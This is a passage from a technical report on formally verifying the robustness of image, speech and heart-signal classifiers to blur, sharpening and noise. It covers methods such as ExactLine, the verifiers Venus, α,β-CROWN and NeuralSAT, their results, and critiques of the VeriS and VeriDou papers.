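With a single variable, a verifier can avoid relaxation altogether. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores along a segment are linear functions of z between a finite number of breakpoints. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm called ExactLine that finds all of these breakpoints. It starts with the two ends of the segment and goes through the network one layer at a time:

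1. At an affine layer, compute the layer's output at each breakpoint. An affine map keeps straight pieces straight, so there are no new breakpoints.
2. At a ReLU layer, find where each neuron's input crosses zero within each piece, and add those positions as breakpoints.
3. Apply the ReLU at every breakpoint and continue to the next layer.

If a neuron's input goes from q at one end of a piece to r at the other, it crosses zero a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. In the example, the three inputs are (6, −6, 6) at z = 0 and (6, 2, 2) at z = 1. The first stays at 6, so it never crosses zero. The second crosses at 6/8 = 0.75. The third would cross at −6/(2 − 6) = 1.5, which is outside the piece, so the only new breakpoint is 0.75.

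Every score is linear between neighbouring breakpoints, so the margin is too, and its smallest value on each interval is at one of the two ends. Running the network at the breakpoints is therefore enough to verify the whole range of strengths. Here the margins at z = 0, 0.75 and 1 are 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the worst margin is exactly 0.5, found without computing a bound.

Testing a grid of evenly spaced strengths, by contrast, can miss a narrow range where the network fails. Sotoudeh and Thakur found such a case in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of approaching aircraft, ExactLine revealed a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn within a range where it otherwise advised a weak one. Their sampled version of the same plot did not show this stretch.

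The method also handles convolution, batch normalisation and max pooling. Pooling adds a breakpoint wherever a different pixel becomes the largest in its block.

The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth. A layer of d ReLUs can cut each piece into at most d + 1, so l layers give at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces. This limit is 66,049 for two layers of 256 neurons and about 3 · 10¹⁴ for six. Actual counts are far lower because most neurons are stable along any one segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. They also found that networks trained for provable robustness are much closer to linear along such lines, so their pieces should be easier to enumerate.

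With two variables, the perturbation set becomes a flat region whose pieces are polygons. Two endpoints can't describe a polygon, so ExactLine doesn't apply, but input splitting still works. The experiments below all used general-purpose verifiers instead of enumeration, even though every query has just one variable.

### Results for blurring and sharpening

Brückner and Lomuscio ran Venus with input splitting on the same 197 instances for which the pixel box had verified nothing. They tested six filters (box blur, sharpen and motion blur at four angles) in four sizes, with five upper limits on the strength, for 120 queries per instance and 23,640 in total. None reached the 1,800-second time limit on a server with a 28-core processor.

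ResNet18 is the largest network in the experiments. The table shows how many of its 50 instances Venus verified. In each cell, the first number is for box blur and the second for sharpen:

| Kernel size | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46, 46 | 45, 46 | 43, 46 | 37, 46 | 32, 46 |
| 5 | 46, 46 | 42, 46 | 35, 46 | 24, 46 | 22, 43 |
| 7 | 46, 46 | 42, 45 | 38, 45 | 22, 43 | 14, 40 |
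| 9 | 46, 46 | 43, 44 | 37, 43 | 22, 41 | 10, 40 |

All the other instances were unsafe. The network classifies all 50 original images correctly, but four fail under even the weakest box blur, so those four must be close to a decision boundary.

Each range of strengths contains the one before, so the counts cannot rise from left to right. They can rise from top to bottom, because different kernel sizes move the image along different segments. At strengths up to 0.6, for example, Venus verified more instances for the 7×7 box blur than for the 5×5 one.

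Sharpening did much less damage, although it changes the image by roughly as much as box blur does. Box blur moves each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, and sharpening moves it away from a similar average by a similar amount. Brückner and Lomuscio's explanation is that blurring destroys information, while sharpening emphasises texture and edges.

The pattern is similar on the other benchmarks. These are the numbers verified at the hardest setting, size 9 and strengths up to 1.0:

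| Benchmark | Instances | Box blur | Sharpen | Motion, 0° | Motion, 45° | Motion, 90° | Motion, 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc | 45 | 9 | 43 | 26 | 16 | 36 | 13 |
| resnet18 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| oval21 | 30 | 10 | 26 | 13 | 11 | 18 | 14 |
| sri_resnet_a | 72 | 18 | 58 | 34 | 21 | 37 | 21 |
| Total | 197 | 47 | 167 | 92 | 65 | 108 | 69 |

Venus verified 20% of the box blur instances on both the small digit networks and the much larger ResNet18. Brückner and Lomuscio concluded that the size and strength of the kernel affect the result much more than the size of the network, whereas network size usually matters a great deal when verifying over a pixel box.

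The angle of the motion blur made the biggest difference on handwritten digits. At size 3 it hardly mattered, with 42 to 44 of the 45 instances verified at full strength. At size 9, the count ranged from 13 at 135° to 36 at 90° (horizontal blur). Part of this difference arises because diagonal blurs are longer at the same nominal size. Nine entries span about 11.3 pixels along a diagonal, compared with 8 pixels along a row or column. Length can't explain the gap between vertical blur (26) and horizontal blur (36), which are equally long. On ResNet18, horizontal blur was the least harmful at strengths up to 0.6 but had no advantage at full strength.

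An unsafe verdict at these settings doesn't necessarily mean the network is flawed. A full 9×9 box blur replaces each pixel of a 32×32 photograph with the average of 81 pixels, about 8% of the image, and a person might not recognise the result either.

The paper lists run times without a unit. If they are total seconds for all instances of a benchmark, a query took about 2 seconds on mnist_fc and oval21, 2.4 to 4.5 seconds on sri_resnet_a, and 75 to 300 seconds on ResNet18. For ResNet18 and the 9×9 box blur, the total rose from 7,914 at strengths up to 0.2 to 14,980 at 0.6, then fell back to 7,911 at 1.0. A longer range needs more splitting, but at full strength 40 of the 50 queries had a counterexample, and a query ends as soon as the verifier finds one. (One entry for sri_resnet_a, 39 verified and 3 unsafe out of 72, must be a misprint for 69 verified. At twice the strength, the paper reports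 63 verified, and the count can't rise with strength.)

### Results for filters on speech, heart signals and images

The VeriS experiments cover more kinds of data and use a much shorter time limit, 30 seconds per filter query, on a machine with a GPU. With NeuralSAT as the verifier, VeriS solved 3,342 of 3,564 filter queries, or 94%.

A query counts as "solved" here if it ended with a definite answer, either a proof or a counterexample. Of the 3,342 solved queries, 2,582 were verified and 760 were unsafe. Another 222 timed out, so 94% of all queries were solved and 72% were verified. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* mixes up the two terms in its abstract, which states that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of all specifications. That figure includes counterexamples and also covers the harder time-warping queries.

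The difference grows with the strength of the filter. Each cell gives the number verified, unsafe and timed out:

| Data | Queries per column | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 360 | 360, 0, 0 | 349, 1, 10 | 296, 45, 19 |
| Heart signals | 288 | 248, 5, 35 | 153, 79, 56 | 77, 174, 37 |
| Images | 540 | 523, 17, 0 | 374, 145, 21 | 202, 294, 44 |

For images, the proportion solved falls only from 100% to 92% as the limit rises from 0.1 to 1.0, while the proportion verified falls from 97% to 37%. The solved rate mainly measures the verifier's performance, while the verified rate also depends on how robust the networks are. At full strength, most image queries have a real blurred image as a counterexample.

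The speech networks were the most robust. The paper suggests that filtering preserves the features needed to recognise a keyword but changes heart signals considerably. Heart signals also account for 128 of the 222 timeouts, including 35 at the lowest strength. Each of these queries covers a single segment of inputs to a network of convolutions, pooling and ReLUs, so exact enumeration would be a natural way to try to settle them.

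The paper also compares VeriS with an over-approximation based on pixel boxes. The original neighbourhood bounds don't allow negative kernel entries, so VeriS's developers extended them. They took the smallest and largest entries of the kernel, let every entry vary between those two values, and calculated the worst case for each output. On the same 3,564 queries:

| Encoding | Verified | Unsafe | Timeout |
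|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | 0 | 3,546 | 18 |
| VeriS | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |

At least 2,564 queries were therefore unsafe over the box but verified along the segment. In those cases, the filter can't produce the box's counterexample from the input at any permitted strength.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of linking the pixels. The extended bounds don't use the positions of the kernel's entries or their sum, so the box is far wider than necessary for a known filter. A fairer baseline would give each pixel its exact range under that filter, like [0, 2], [2, 6] and [0, 2] in the running example. The paper acknowledges that its interval bounds may not be the tightest possible. Mohapatra and colleagues did use each pixel's own range in their hue experiment and found a twelvefold improvement before splitting, so a large gain would probably remain.

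### The leading verifiers

Since the prepended layer is an ordinary layer, users can switch to a better verifier whenever one appears. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. These are the top four tools of 2026, with scores for the main track from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues:

| Verifier | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Solved in 2026, of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples in 2026 |
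|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck is a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It scored within 3% of the winner. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and optimised ReLU slopes with branch and bound on a GPU. In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

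NeuralSAT dropped from second place to fourth, with 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The VeriS results relied on NeuralSAT, so this count is a reason for some caution about them, though the contest report does not separate false proofs from missing counterexamples. On the speech and heart filters, α,β-CROWN with input splitting solved about as many queries as NeuralSAT.

The contest has no blur benchmark, so its overall ranking is only a rough guide to performance on blur queries. The closest match is a group of benchmarks with few inputs, such as aircraft collision avoidance, which has five. In 2025, α,β-CROWN improved its input splitting for such problems with a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a piece that are already proved and tightens the hidden-layer ranges for the rest. Its developers report that this can cut both the problem size and the running time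 by more than half on networks that certify the stability of control systems. Venus, the verifier behind Brückner and Lomuscio's results, did not take part in either year.

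## Freeing every kernel entry and adding pixel noise

When a single strength variable controls a blur kernel, all its entries change together. The perturbation set therefore excludes slightly lopsided blurs and blurs at angles between the tested ones. VeriDou, a tool Duong and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, gives every kernel entry its own variable. It also lets each pixel vary slightly and independently, because images from a shaking camera also contain sensor noise.

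### One variable per entry

For a kernel with k₁ rows and k₂ columns, VeriDou uses

K(Z) = Σ Uᵢⱼzᵢⱼ + Id, with each zᵢⱼ between its own bounds lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ.

Uᵢⱼ is a kernel with a 1 at position (i, j) and zeros elsewhere, and Id is the identity kernel. Each variable is therefore the amount by which one entry differs from the identity kernel, and the image is unchanged when all the variables are 0.

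This is still a parameterised kernel, so the theorem behind the prepended layer applies:

X ∗ K(Z) = Σ (X ∗ Uᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ + X

Convolving with Uᵢⱼ only shifts the image, so the layer's weights are k₁k₂ shifted copies of the photograph, one per column. (The paper writes the weight matrix as the sum of these copies, which would merge them into one image. Its stated dimensions show that they belong side by side.)

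In the running example, the kernel (a, 1 + c, b) turns the row (0, 6, 0) into (6b, 6 + 6c, 6a), so each pixel depends on its own variable. A real photograph has far more pixels than the kernel has entries, so most of the dependence between pixels remains. A 5×5 kernel gives a set of at most 25 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

### Adding the noise

VeriDou adds the noise after the convolution. Each pixel gets a variable r between −ε and ε, and a fixed mask C of zeros and ones selects the pixels that can change. The whole layer computes

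Σ (X ∗ Uᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ + X + R·C,

where R·C multiplies each pixel's noise by its mask value. This is affine in all the variables together, which it would not be with the noise before the blur.

The extended network has k₁k₂ + d inputs, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 9×9 kernel and the largest images in the experiments (9,408 values), that makes 9,489 inputs. Stored as a dense matrix, the layer has about 89 million weights, nearly all of which are zeros in the noise part. By comparison, the largest network tested has 3.8 million parameters.

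The number of input variables matters more than the memory use. Halving the range of each of the 25 kernel variables once gives 33,554,432 pieces, so input splitting loses the advantage it had with one strength variable. Exact enumeration along a segment also no longer applies.

### Covering a range of angles

To cover motion blur at every angle from 0° to 45°, Duong and colleagues mark each cell that the blur line crosses as it rotates. Those cells get variables, and the rest stay at 0. Their 5×5 example has 11 free cells:

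| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | free | free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | free | free | free | free | free |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | free | free |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | free |

At x columns from the centre, a line at angle θ is x·tan θ rows from the middle row, and rounding this distance gives the cell. At 30° the distance is 0.58 rows for the inner columns and 1.15 for the outer ones. Both round to 1, so the line passes through row 2 on one side of the centre and row 4 on the other. At 15° the distances are 0.27 and 0.54, so only the outer cells are outside the middle row. At 45° the line is the diagonal.

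If each line goes through the nearest cell in every column, there are only four different 5×5 line kernels between 0° and 45°. Duong and colleagues correctly argue that interpolated kernels can't capture an angle such as 30° when the target kernels are those for 0° and 45°, but four one-variable queries would cover all four patterns. The 11 free cells allow much more than rotation, including bent lines, which a shaking camera can produce, and kernels in which all 11 cells are filled at once.

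### Does the set contain every interpolated kernel?

Duong and colleagues state that it does. Their lemma takes any mixture of target kernels K₁, …, Kₙ with strengths z₁, …, zₙ and sets the variable for entry (p, q) to

z*ₚᵩ = Σ zᵢ(Kᵢ − Id)ₚᵩ.

Substituting these values into K(Z) gives back the mixture. The algebra is correct, but the proof, both in the paper and in its supplement, omits a check that the values lie within the bounds. The lemma holds if the variables are unbounded or the bounds are wide enough.

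At full strength, the three-tap box blur from the running example differs from the identity kernel by (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), so the centre variable's range must include −2/3. A range of [0, 1/3] for all three variables excludes every interpolated kernel except the identity, because any blur reduces the centre weight.

The rotating-line example in the paper has this problem. It gives all 11 variables the range [0, 1/5] and cites the definition above, but the matrix as printed leaves out the identity kernel. Both readings fail, in different ways:

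| | Centre entry | Sum of entries | Contains the original image | Contains the full blurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity added, as defined | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 3.2 | Yes | No |
| Matrix as printed | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 2.2 | No | Yes |
| Centre variable in [−4/5, 0] | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 3 | Yes | Yes |

On the first reading, the identity is the only kernel in the set that sums to 1. All the others keep the sharp image at full strength or more and add shifted copies of it. On the second reading, the set contains the full-strength blurs at all four angles but none of the weaker interpolations, because their centre entries are above 0.2. It also contains the all-zero kernel, which produces a black image.

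The last row of the table gives the fix. For a target kernel P and strengths up to 1, the range of each variable must contain both 0 and the matching entry of P − Id. Such ranges are easy to choose, and the experiments may well have used them, but the paper doesn't list its bounds for motion blur. Without those bounds, readers can't tell from the lemma alone whether the sets in the results are nested.

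### Brightness changes

Correct entry bounds still don't keep the kernel's sum at 1, because entries with separate intervals can all be at their upper limits, or all at their lower limits, at the same time. For the three-tap blur with outer variables in [0, 1/3] and the centre variable in [−2/3, 0], the sum ranges from 1/3 to 5/3. Even if each entry of a 9×9 kernel can vary by only 0.01, the sum can change by 0.81 in either direction, which changes the brightness of a uniform region by up to 81%.

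In the running example, the three-tap bounds give the pixels the ranges [0, 2], [2, 6] and [0, 2], with no link between them. This is exactly the box that the shared strength variable was meant to avoid. The effect on the first two neurons is:

| Perturbation set | Neuron (1, 1, 1) | Neuron (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated blur | 6 exactly | [−6, 2] |
| Free entries with sum 1 | 6 exactly | [−6, 2] |
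| Free entries | [2, 10] | [−6, 2] |
| Free entries and noise of up to 0.5 | [0.5, 11.5] | [−7.5, 3.5] |

Freeing the kernel entries can change a verdict from safe to unsafe. In the earlier example, the margin was the second neuron's output plus the middle pixel minus 2.5, and it never fell below 0.5 under the interpolated blur. The kernel (0, 1/3, 0) is within the free-entry bounds and turns the image into (0, 2, 0). The second neuron then outputs 0, so the margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. A verifier would correctly report this query as unsafe, but the counterexample is a darkened image with no blur. If the kernel entries must sum to 1, the smallest margin is again 0.5.

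If a user also wants robustness to exposure changes, it is better to give brightness its own variable with a chosen range, so that the kernel size doesn't determine how much darkening the proof has to cover.

### Keeping the sum at 1

The missing condition is a single linear equation requiring the variables zᵢⱼ to add up to 0. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, which has the same lead author as VeriDou, points out that input intervals can't express such a condition, and that constraint-based solvers could but don't scale to realistic networks.

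There is a way to enforce the equation with intervals alone, which is to remove the centre variable. If the centre entry is always 1 minus the others, the image becomes

X + Σ zᵢⱼ(X ∗ Uᵢⱼ − X),

where the sum leaves out the centre. Each variable now moves some weight from the centre to one neighbour. The layer is still affine, has one input fewer, and keeps the sum at 1 for any values of the variables.

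For a single blur kernel P with non-negative entries, nothing else is needed, because letting each outer entry range from 0 to its value in P keeps the centre between its value in P and 1. A 3×3 box blur would have eight variables, each between 0 and 1/9. The set would include the interpolated blur and every lopsided version within those limits, and none of them would change the brightness in the interior of the image.

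For the rotating line, elimination solves only part of the problem. Ten outer entries of up to 1/5 can add up to 2, so the centre could fall to −1. To keep it at 1/5 or above, the outer entries must add up to at most 4/5. This is an inequality over several inputs, and a verifier has to support it in three places:

- When it computes bounds, it must minimise each linear expression over the allowed kernels only. With one limit on the sum, this takes little more than sorting the coefficients: start with every variable at 0, then raise those with the most negative coefficients first until the total reaches 4/5.
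- When it splits the inputs, it must discard pieces that contain no allowed kernel.
- When it searches for counterexamples, it must keep each candidate within the limit, or it will report images that the specification excludes.

ImageStars already include inequalities of this kind. A bound propagation tool that accepts only intervals would need the changes above, which are small compared with the rest of the tool. The computational difficulty still comes from the network's unstable neurons.

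### The experiments

Duong and colleagues generated 14,340 queries from five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks (mnist_fc, oval21 and sri_resnet_a) also appeared in Brückner and Lomuscio's experiments. The other two use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. The networks have between 270,000 and 3.8 million parameters. Duong and colleagues used kernel sizes of 5, 7 and 9 and noise of up to 0.04, or about 10 of 255 brightness levels.

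The total consists of 8,400 queries for motion blur at seven fixed angles, 3,240 for ranges of angles and 2,700 for random kernels. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Venus each ran on all of them, with a 30-second limit per query.

These are the results for the 300 instances at 0°, as verified, unsafe and timeout:

| Perturbation set | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated blur | 169, 73, 58 | 183, 69, 48 | 142, 34, 124 |
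| Free entries | 135, 120, 45 | 126, 120, 54 | 113, 116, 71 |
| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 75, 163, 62 | 81, 162, 57 | 60, 150, 90 |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 50, 206, 44 | 56, 203, 41 | 28, 192, 80 |

The supplement reports that "robustness accuracy" with α,β-CROWN falls from 56.3% to 16.7%. Those percentages count every timeout as a failure, so the true share of robust instances is between 56.3% and 75.7% for the interpolated blur, and between 16.7% and 31.3% with free entries and full noise.

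Enlarging the perturbation set can only lower the number of robust instances or leave it unchanged. The set with noise contains the free-entry set, which contains the interpolated kernels if the bounds are wide enough. The table compares four different specifications on the same networks, so the lower numbers don't mean that the proofs for the interpolated blur were wrong.

The size of the fall is informative, but the noise accounts for much of it. Even with all kernel variables at 0, the last set in the table contains the ordinary pixel-noise ball of radius 0.04, which is larger than 8/255, the largest radius in the robustness queries mentioned at the start of the report. Any network with a standard adversarial example within radius 0.04 is therefore unsafe on this set even without blurring.

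Duong and colleagues also report that, with Venus, the full set produced up to eight times as many counterexamples as the interpolated one, most clearly at 75°, where the count rose from 23 to 190. But Venus timed out on 126 of the 300 interpolated queries at that angle, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found 73 counterexamples among the same 300. The full set's 190 is about 2.6 times that number. Brückner and Lomuscio allowed Venus 1,800 seconds per query and had no timeouts in this kind of test.

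### Two meanings of 0°

In VeriDou's experiments, 0° means horizontal blur, while Brückner and Lomuscio use it for vertical blur. The diagonal labels also differ. The rotating line above ends on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which Brückner and Lomuscio label 135°.

With the labels matched, horizontal blur did less damage than vertical blur in both papers. Brückner and Lomuscio saw this with their digit classifiers. In the newer experiments, α,β-CROWN found 73 counterexamples for the interpolated horizontal blur and 81 for the vertical one, while NeuralSAT found 69 and 80. The 45° blur was the most harmful, with 105 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN and 100 from NeuralSAT.

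### Ranges of angles and random kernels

On the 270 instances for the range from 0° to 30°, α,β-CROWN verified 189 and found 48 unsafe when the perturbation set combined the interpolated kernels for 0°, 15° and 30°. With every kernel entry free, it verified 98 and found 136 unsafe. With noise on all pixels, it verified 51 and found 168 unsafe. Duong and colleagues conclude that the interpolated sets miss counterexamples at intermediate angles.

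The counts don't establish this, because the free cells also allow bent lines, filled-in shapes and changes of brightness. Querying the one kernel that represents the intermediate angle would test it directly. The combined set also had an unsafe rate of 18%, compared with 31% for the 30° blur in the fixed-angle experiment. This is puzzling, because a set that contained the interpolated 30° blur should fail at least as often as that blur does alone. The two experiments probably used different instances or different bounds.

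The random kernels come from a distribution normally used to initialise a network's weights. They are not blurs, but they show how the difficulty grows with the number of free entries. The paper groups them into three "domains" without explaining how these differ. For the first domain, α,β-CROWN's results on 300 instances were:

| Share of entries free | Verified | Unsafe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
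| 20% | 132 | 81 | 87 |
| 50% | 99 | 73 | 128 |
| 100% | 74 | 58 | 168 |

Timeouts nearly doubled, and the other verifiers and domains followed the same pattern. The number of instances the verifier found unsafe fell from 81 to 58 in the last row. If the sets are nested, freeing more entries can't remove a counterexample, so at least 81 instances should still be unsafe, and at least 23 of the 168 timeouts have a counterexample that the verifier missed.

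Motion blur showed no such rise. At 0°, α,β-CROWN's timeouts fell from 58 to 45 when the entries became free, probably because more queries ended early with a counterexample.

### How similar the counterexamples look

Duong and colleagues measured how far the counterexamples are from the original images with two standard scores. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images, and equals 0 if they are identical. SSIM was consistently around 0.8 and LPIPS stayed below 0.3. Both scores varied less for free kernel entries, with or without noise, than for interpolated blurs.

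These scores make it unlikely that most of the counterexamples are black or washed-out images like the extreme cases above. They don't show that a blur could produce the counterexamples, because ordinary adversarial noise also scores well on similarity, since it is hard to see, and a strong but realistic blur can score badly.

The comparison between networks counts only counterexamples with an LPIPS of at most 0.4. Noise alone produced such counterexamples for 0% to 20% of instances, depending on the network, and interpolated blur produced them for up to 53%. Freeing the kernel entries and adding noise produced them for 65% to 99% of instances on four of the benchmarks and for 24% on oval21, whose networks were trained for robustness.

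A separate test changed the two parts one at a time. The figures are the percentages of instances with a counterexample:

| Kernel variables | Noise | oval21 | mnist_fc | sri_resnet_a | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 15 | 21 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 20 | 33 | 61 | 88 | 75 |

Freeing the kernel had a much larger effect here than quadrupling the noise. Some of that effect may come from brightness, because if all 25 entries of a 5×5 kernel can rise by 0.1, their sum can reach 3.5. Running the same test with the sum fixed at 1 would show how much of the effect is due to brightness.

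The values in the first row match the rates for noise alone in the comparison between networks: 0% on CIFAR-100, 5% on mnist_fc and oval21, and a maximum of 20%. That comparison may therefore have used noise of 0.01 alone but 0.04 in combination with the kernel. If so, it overstates what the combination adds.

### Narrow or broad sets

Duong and colleagues argue for broad sets because a real disturbance never follows a predefined kernel exactly. Camera shake is uneven, its angle is arbitrary, and noise comes with it. In some of their examples, the interpolated query was verified even though its set included heavily blurred images, but the broader set contained a misclassified image that looks almost like the original. A proof over a narrow set can therefore mislead users who take it as evidence of robustness to blur in general.

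Brückner and Lomuscio argue the opposite, based on their results with the pixel box. They say such a broad set gives loose bounds and counterexamples that are hard to interpret. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* goes further and calls such counterexamples spurious.

VeriDou's sets are much smaller than the pixel box, which helps explain why α,β-CROWN verified 50 of 300 instances at 0° even with noise on every pixel. For those 50, the broad set is clearly preferable because one proof covers every kernel within the bounds together with the noise. The objection applies to the 206 unsafe instances, where the blur, a change in brightness, the noise, or some combination could have caused the verdict.

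Unlike a counterexample from the pixel box, one from VeriDou lists its kernel and noise separately. Adding up the kernel's entries shows whether the brightness changed. Rerunning the network once with only the noise set to 0 and once with only the kernel variables set to 0 shows whether either part alone is enough to cause the error. The paper doesn't report such a breakdown. If the blur alone causes the error and its kernel sums to 1, someone who knows the camera still has to judge whether it could produce that kernel.

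## When two unknown quantities multiply

The prepended layer is affine only because the image is fixed. If the image also varied, the output pixels would contain products of two unknowns, called bilinear terms, which no affine layer can compute exactly. Such products appear when noise comes before the blur, when one unknown blur follows another, and when the network's weights are uncertain.

### Noise before the blur

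In a camera, motion and optics blur the light before the sensor adds noise, so VeriDou's order, with noise added after the blur, usually fits. The opposite order occurs when software smooths or resizes a photograph that is already noisy.

Let r be a noise image with every entry between −ε and ε, and let K(z) = Az + B, where B is the identity kernel. Then

(X + r) ∗ K(z) = X ∗ K(z) + r + (r ∗ A)z.

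The first two terms are affine in r and z, but the last one multiplies them. In the running example, the middle pixel becomes

6 − 4z + r₂ + (r₁z − 2r₂z + r₃z)/3.

No affine function equals rz. An affine function has the same sum over both pairs of opposite corners of a rectangle, but rz sums to ε over the corners (ε, 1) and (−ε, 0) and to −ε over (−ε, 1) and (ε, 0).

Reversing the order changes both the perturbation patterns and the final form of VeriDou's network, although Duong and colleagues say the final form stays identical. Their formula for the reversed order multiplies the kernel variables by a matrix built from the noisy image instead of the original one. The layer's "weights" therefore contain the noise, which is one of its inputs, so the layer is no longer affine.

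Adding the noise before the blur instead of after it also changes the numbers. Suppose the centre entry of the kernel falls to 1/3, the outer entries stay at 0, and the middle pixel's noise is 0.5. The middle pixel is then 2.5 (6/3 + 0.5) if the noise comes after the blur and about 2.17 (6.5/3) if it comes before. VeriDou's experiments add the noise after the blur, so the mistake doesn't affect their results.

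### Linear bounds for a product

The standard relaxation of a product consists of four linear inequalities, the McCormick bounds. For r in [−ε, ε] and z in [0, 1], the quantities r + ε, ε − r, z and 1 − z are all non-negative, so their products are too. Multiplying out gives the bounds:

| Non-negative product | Bound on rz |
|---|---|
| (r + ε)z | rz ≥ −εz |
| (ε − r)(1 − z) | rz ≥ r + εz − ε |
| (ε − r)z | rz ≤ εz |
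| (r + ε)(1 − z) | rz ≤ r − εz + ε |

The error is largest in the middle, at r = 0 and z = 1/2. The true product there is 0, but both lower bounds equal −ε/2 and both upper bounds equal ε/2.

In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Cutting the range of z into n equal pieces therefore reduces the largest error to ε/(2n), which is ε/4 for two pieces and ε/20 for ten. Each cut in z tightens the relaxation of the products at every pixel, whereas a cut in one noise variable tightens it for only one of the 3,072 products in a 32×32 colour image.

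The relaxed set has a simple interpretation. Let w be the value that the relaxation allows for rz. The four bounds keep w within ±εz and r − w within ±ε(1 − z), so w = zv and r − w = (1 − z)u for some u and v between −ε and ε. Substituting these for every pixel turns the perturbed image into

(1 − z)(X + u) + z(P ∗ (X + v)),

where P is the full-strength blur. This is a cross-fade between a sharp noisy image and a blurred noisy image. In the true set, both images have the same noise, while the relaxation lets the noise differ. The error in the middle comes from u = ε and v = −ε, which cancel in r but leave w = −ε/2.

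At z = 0 and z = 1 only one of the two images remains, so there is no error. A linear expression over this set reaches its extremes at those two ends, so the range of every first-layer neuron is exact. The relaxation can loosen the bounds only from the first unstable ReLU onwards.

This holds for verifiers that keep all four inequalities, as ImageStars can. Bound propagation keeps one lower and one upper plane, and a single plane can be off by 2ε at the far corner. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, let the verifier choose any mixture of the two lower planes and any mixture of the two upper ones, much as it chooses the lower line of a ReLU. For rz, the lower bound becomes

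α(−εz) + (1 − α)(r + εz − ε), with α between 0 and 1.

The two planes cross at the middle point, so every mixture of them has the same error of ε/2 there. Optimising α can tilt the bound to suit the later layers, but only splitting reduces the error at the middle point.

The verifier should relax each product rᵢz before it convolves the results with A. If it computes r ∗ A first and then relaxes the product with z, it has just as many products to relax but loses some of the dependence between neighbouring pixels.

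### Replacing early noise with late noise

For many blurs, the verifier can avoid the products. Each pixel of r ∗ K is a weighted sum of noise values, so its magnitude is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the kernel's entries. For a normalised, non-negative blur, that sum is 1, so any image produced by adding noise of up to ε before the blur can also be produced by adding noise of up to ε after it. A proof for noise added after the blur therefore covers both orders, and the layer remains affine.

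VeriDou's proofs with noise on every pixel therefore also cover early noise for all such kernels in the set. The set's free entries also allow other kernels, including, in the three-tap example, kernels whose entries sum to as much as 5/3. For kernels with that sum, a proof with late noise of ε covers early noise only up to 3ε/5. The argument fails if the noise affects only half the pixels, because the blur spreads early noise to the others.

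Sharpening amplifies noise. The kernel's centre entry is 1 + z and its negative entries add up to −z, so the absolute values of its entries sum to 1 + 2z at every kernel size. At full strength (z = 1), the late noise must therefore reach 3ε. Noise of +ε at the centre and −ε wherever the kernel has a negative entry attains this limit.

A noise bound of 3ε is looser than necessary at low strengths, but multiplying a noise variable by 1 + 2z would reintroduce a product of two unknowns. One solution is to split the range of z and use the largest bound in each piece, such as 2ε for strengths up to 0.5. Another is to make the late noise s a separate variable with the constraints −(1 + 2z)ε ≤ s ≤ (1 + 2z)ε. These are linear in s and z, so a verifier that accepts inequalities between inputs can use them directly.

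Late noise leaves out the correlation that the blur creates. With early noise, neighbouring output pixels average many of the same noise values, so their noise is similar. This matters for neurons that detect edges, because they respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. With a 9×9 box blur, two horizontal neighbours share 72 of their 81 values, so early noise can change the difference between them by at most 18ε/81 = 2ε/9. Late noise can change it by up to 2ε, nine times as much.

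In the running example at full strength, early noise adds (r₁ + r₂)/3, (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 and (r₂ + r₃)/3 to the three pixels. The neuron with weights (1, −1, 1) receives only r₂/3, at most ε/3, while late noise can change its input by 3ε. For ε = 0.5 and all strengths from 0 to 1, the ranges are:

| Encoding | Neuron (1, 1, 1) | Neuron (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early noise, exact | [4.5, 7.5] | [−7.5, 2.17] |
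| Early noise, all four McCormick bounds | [4.5, 7.5] | [−7.5, 2.17] |
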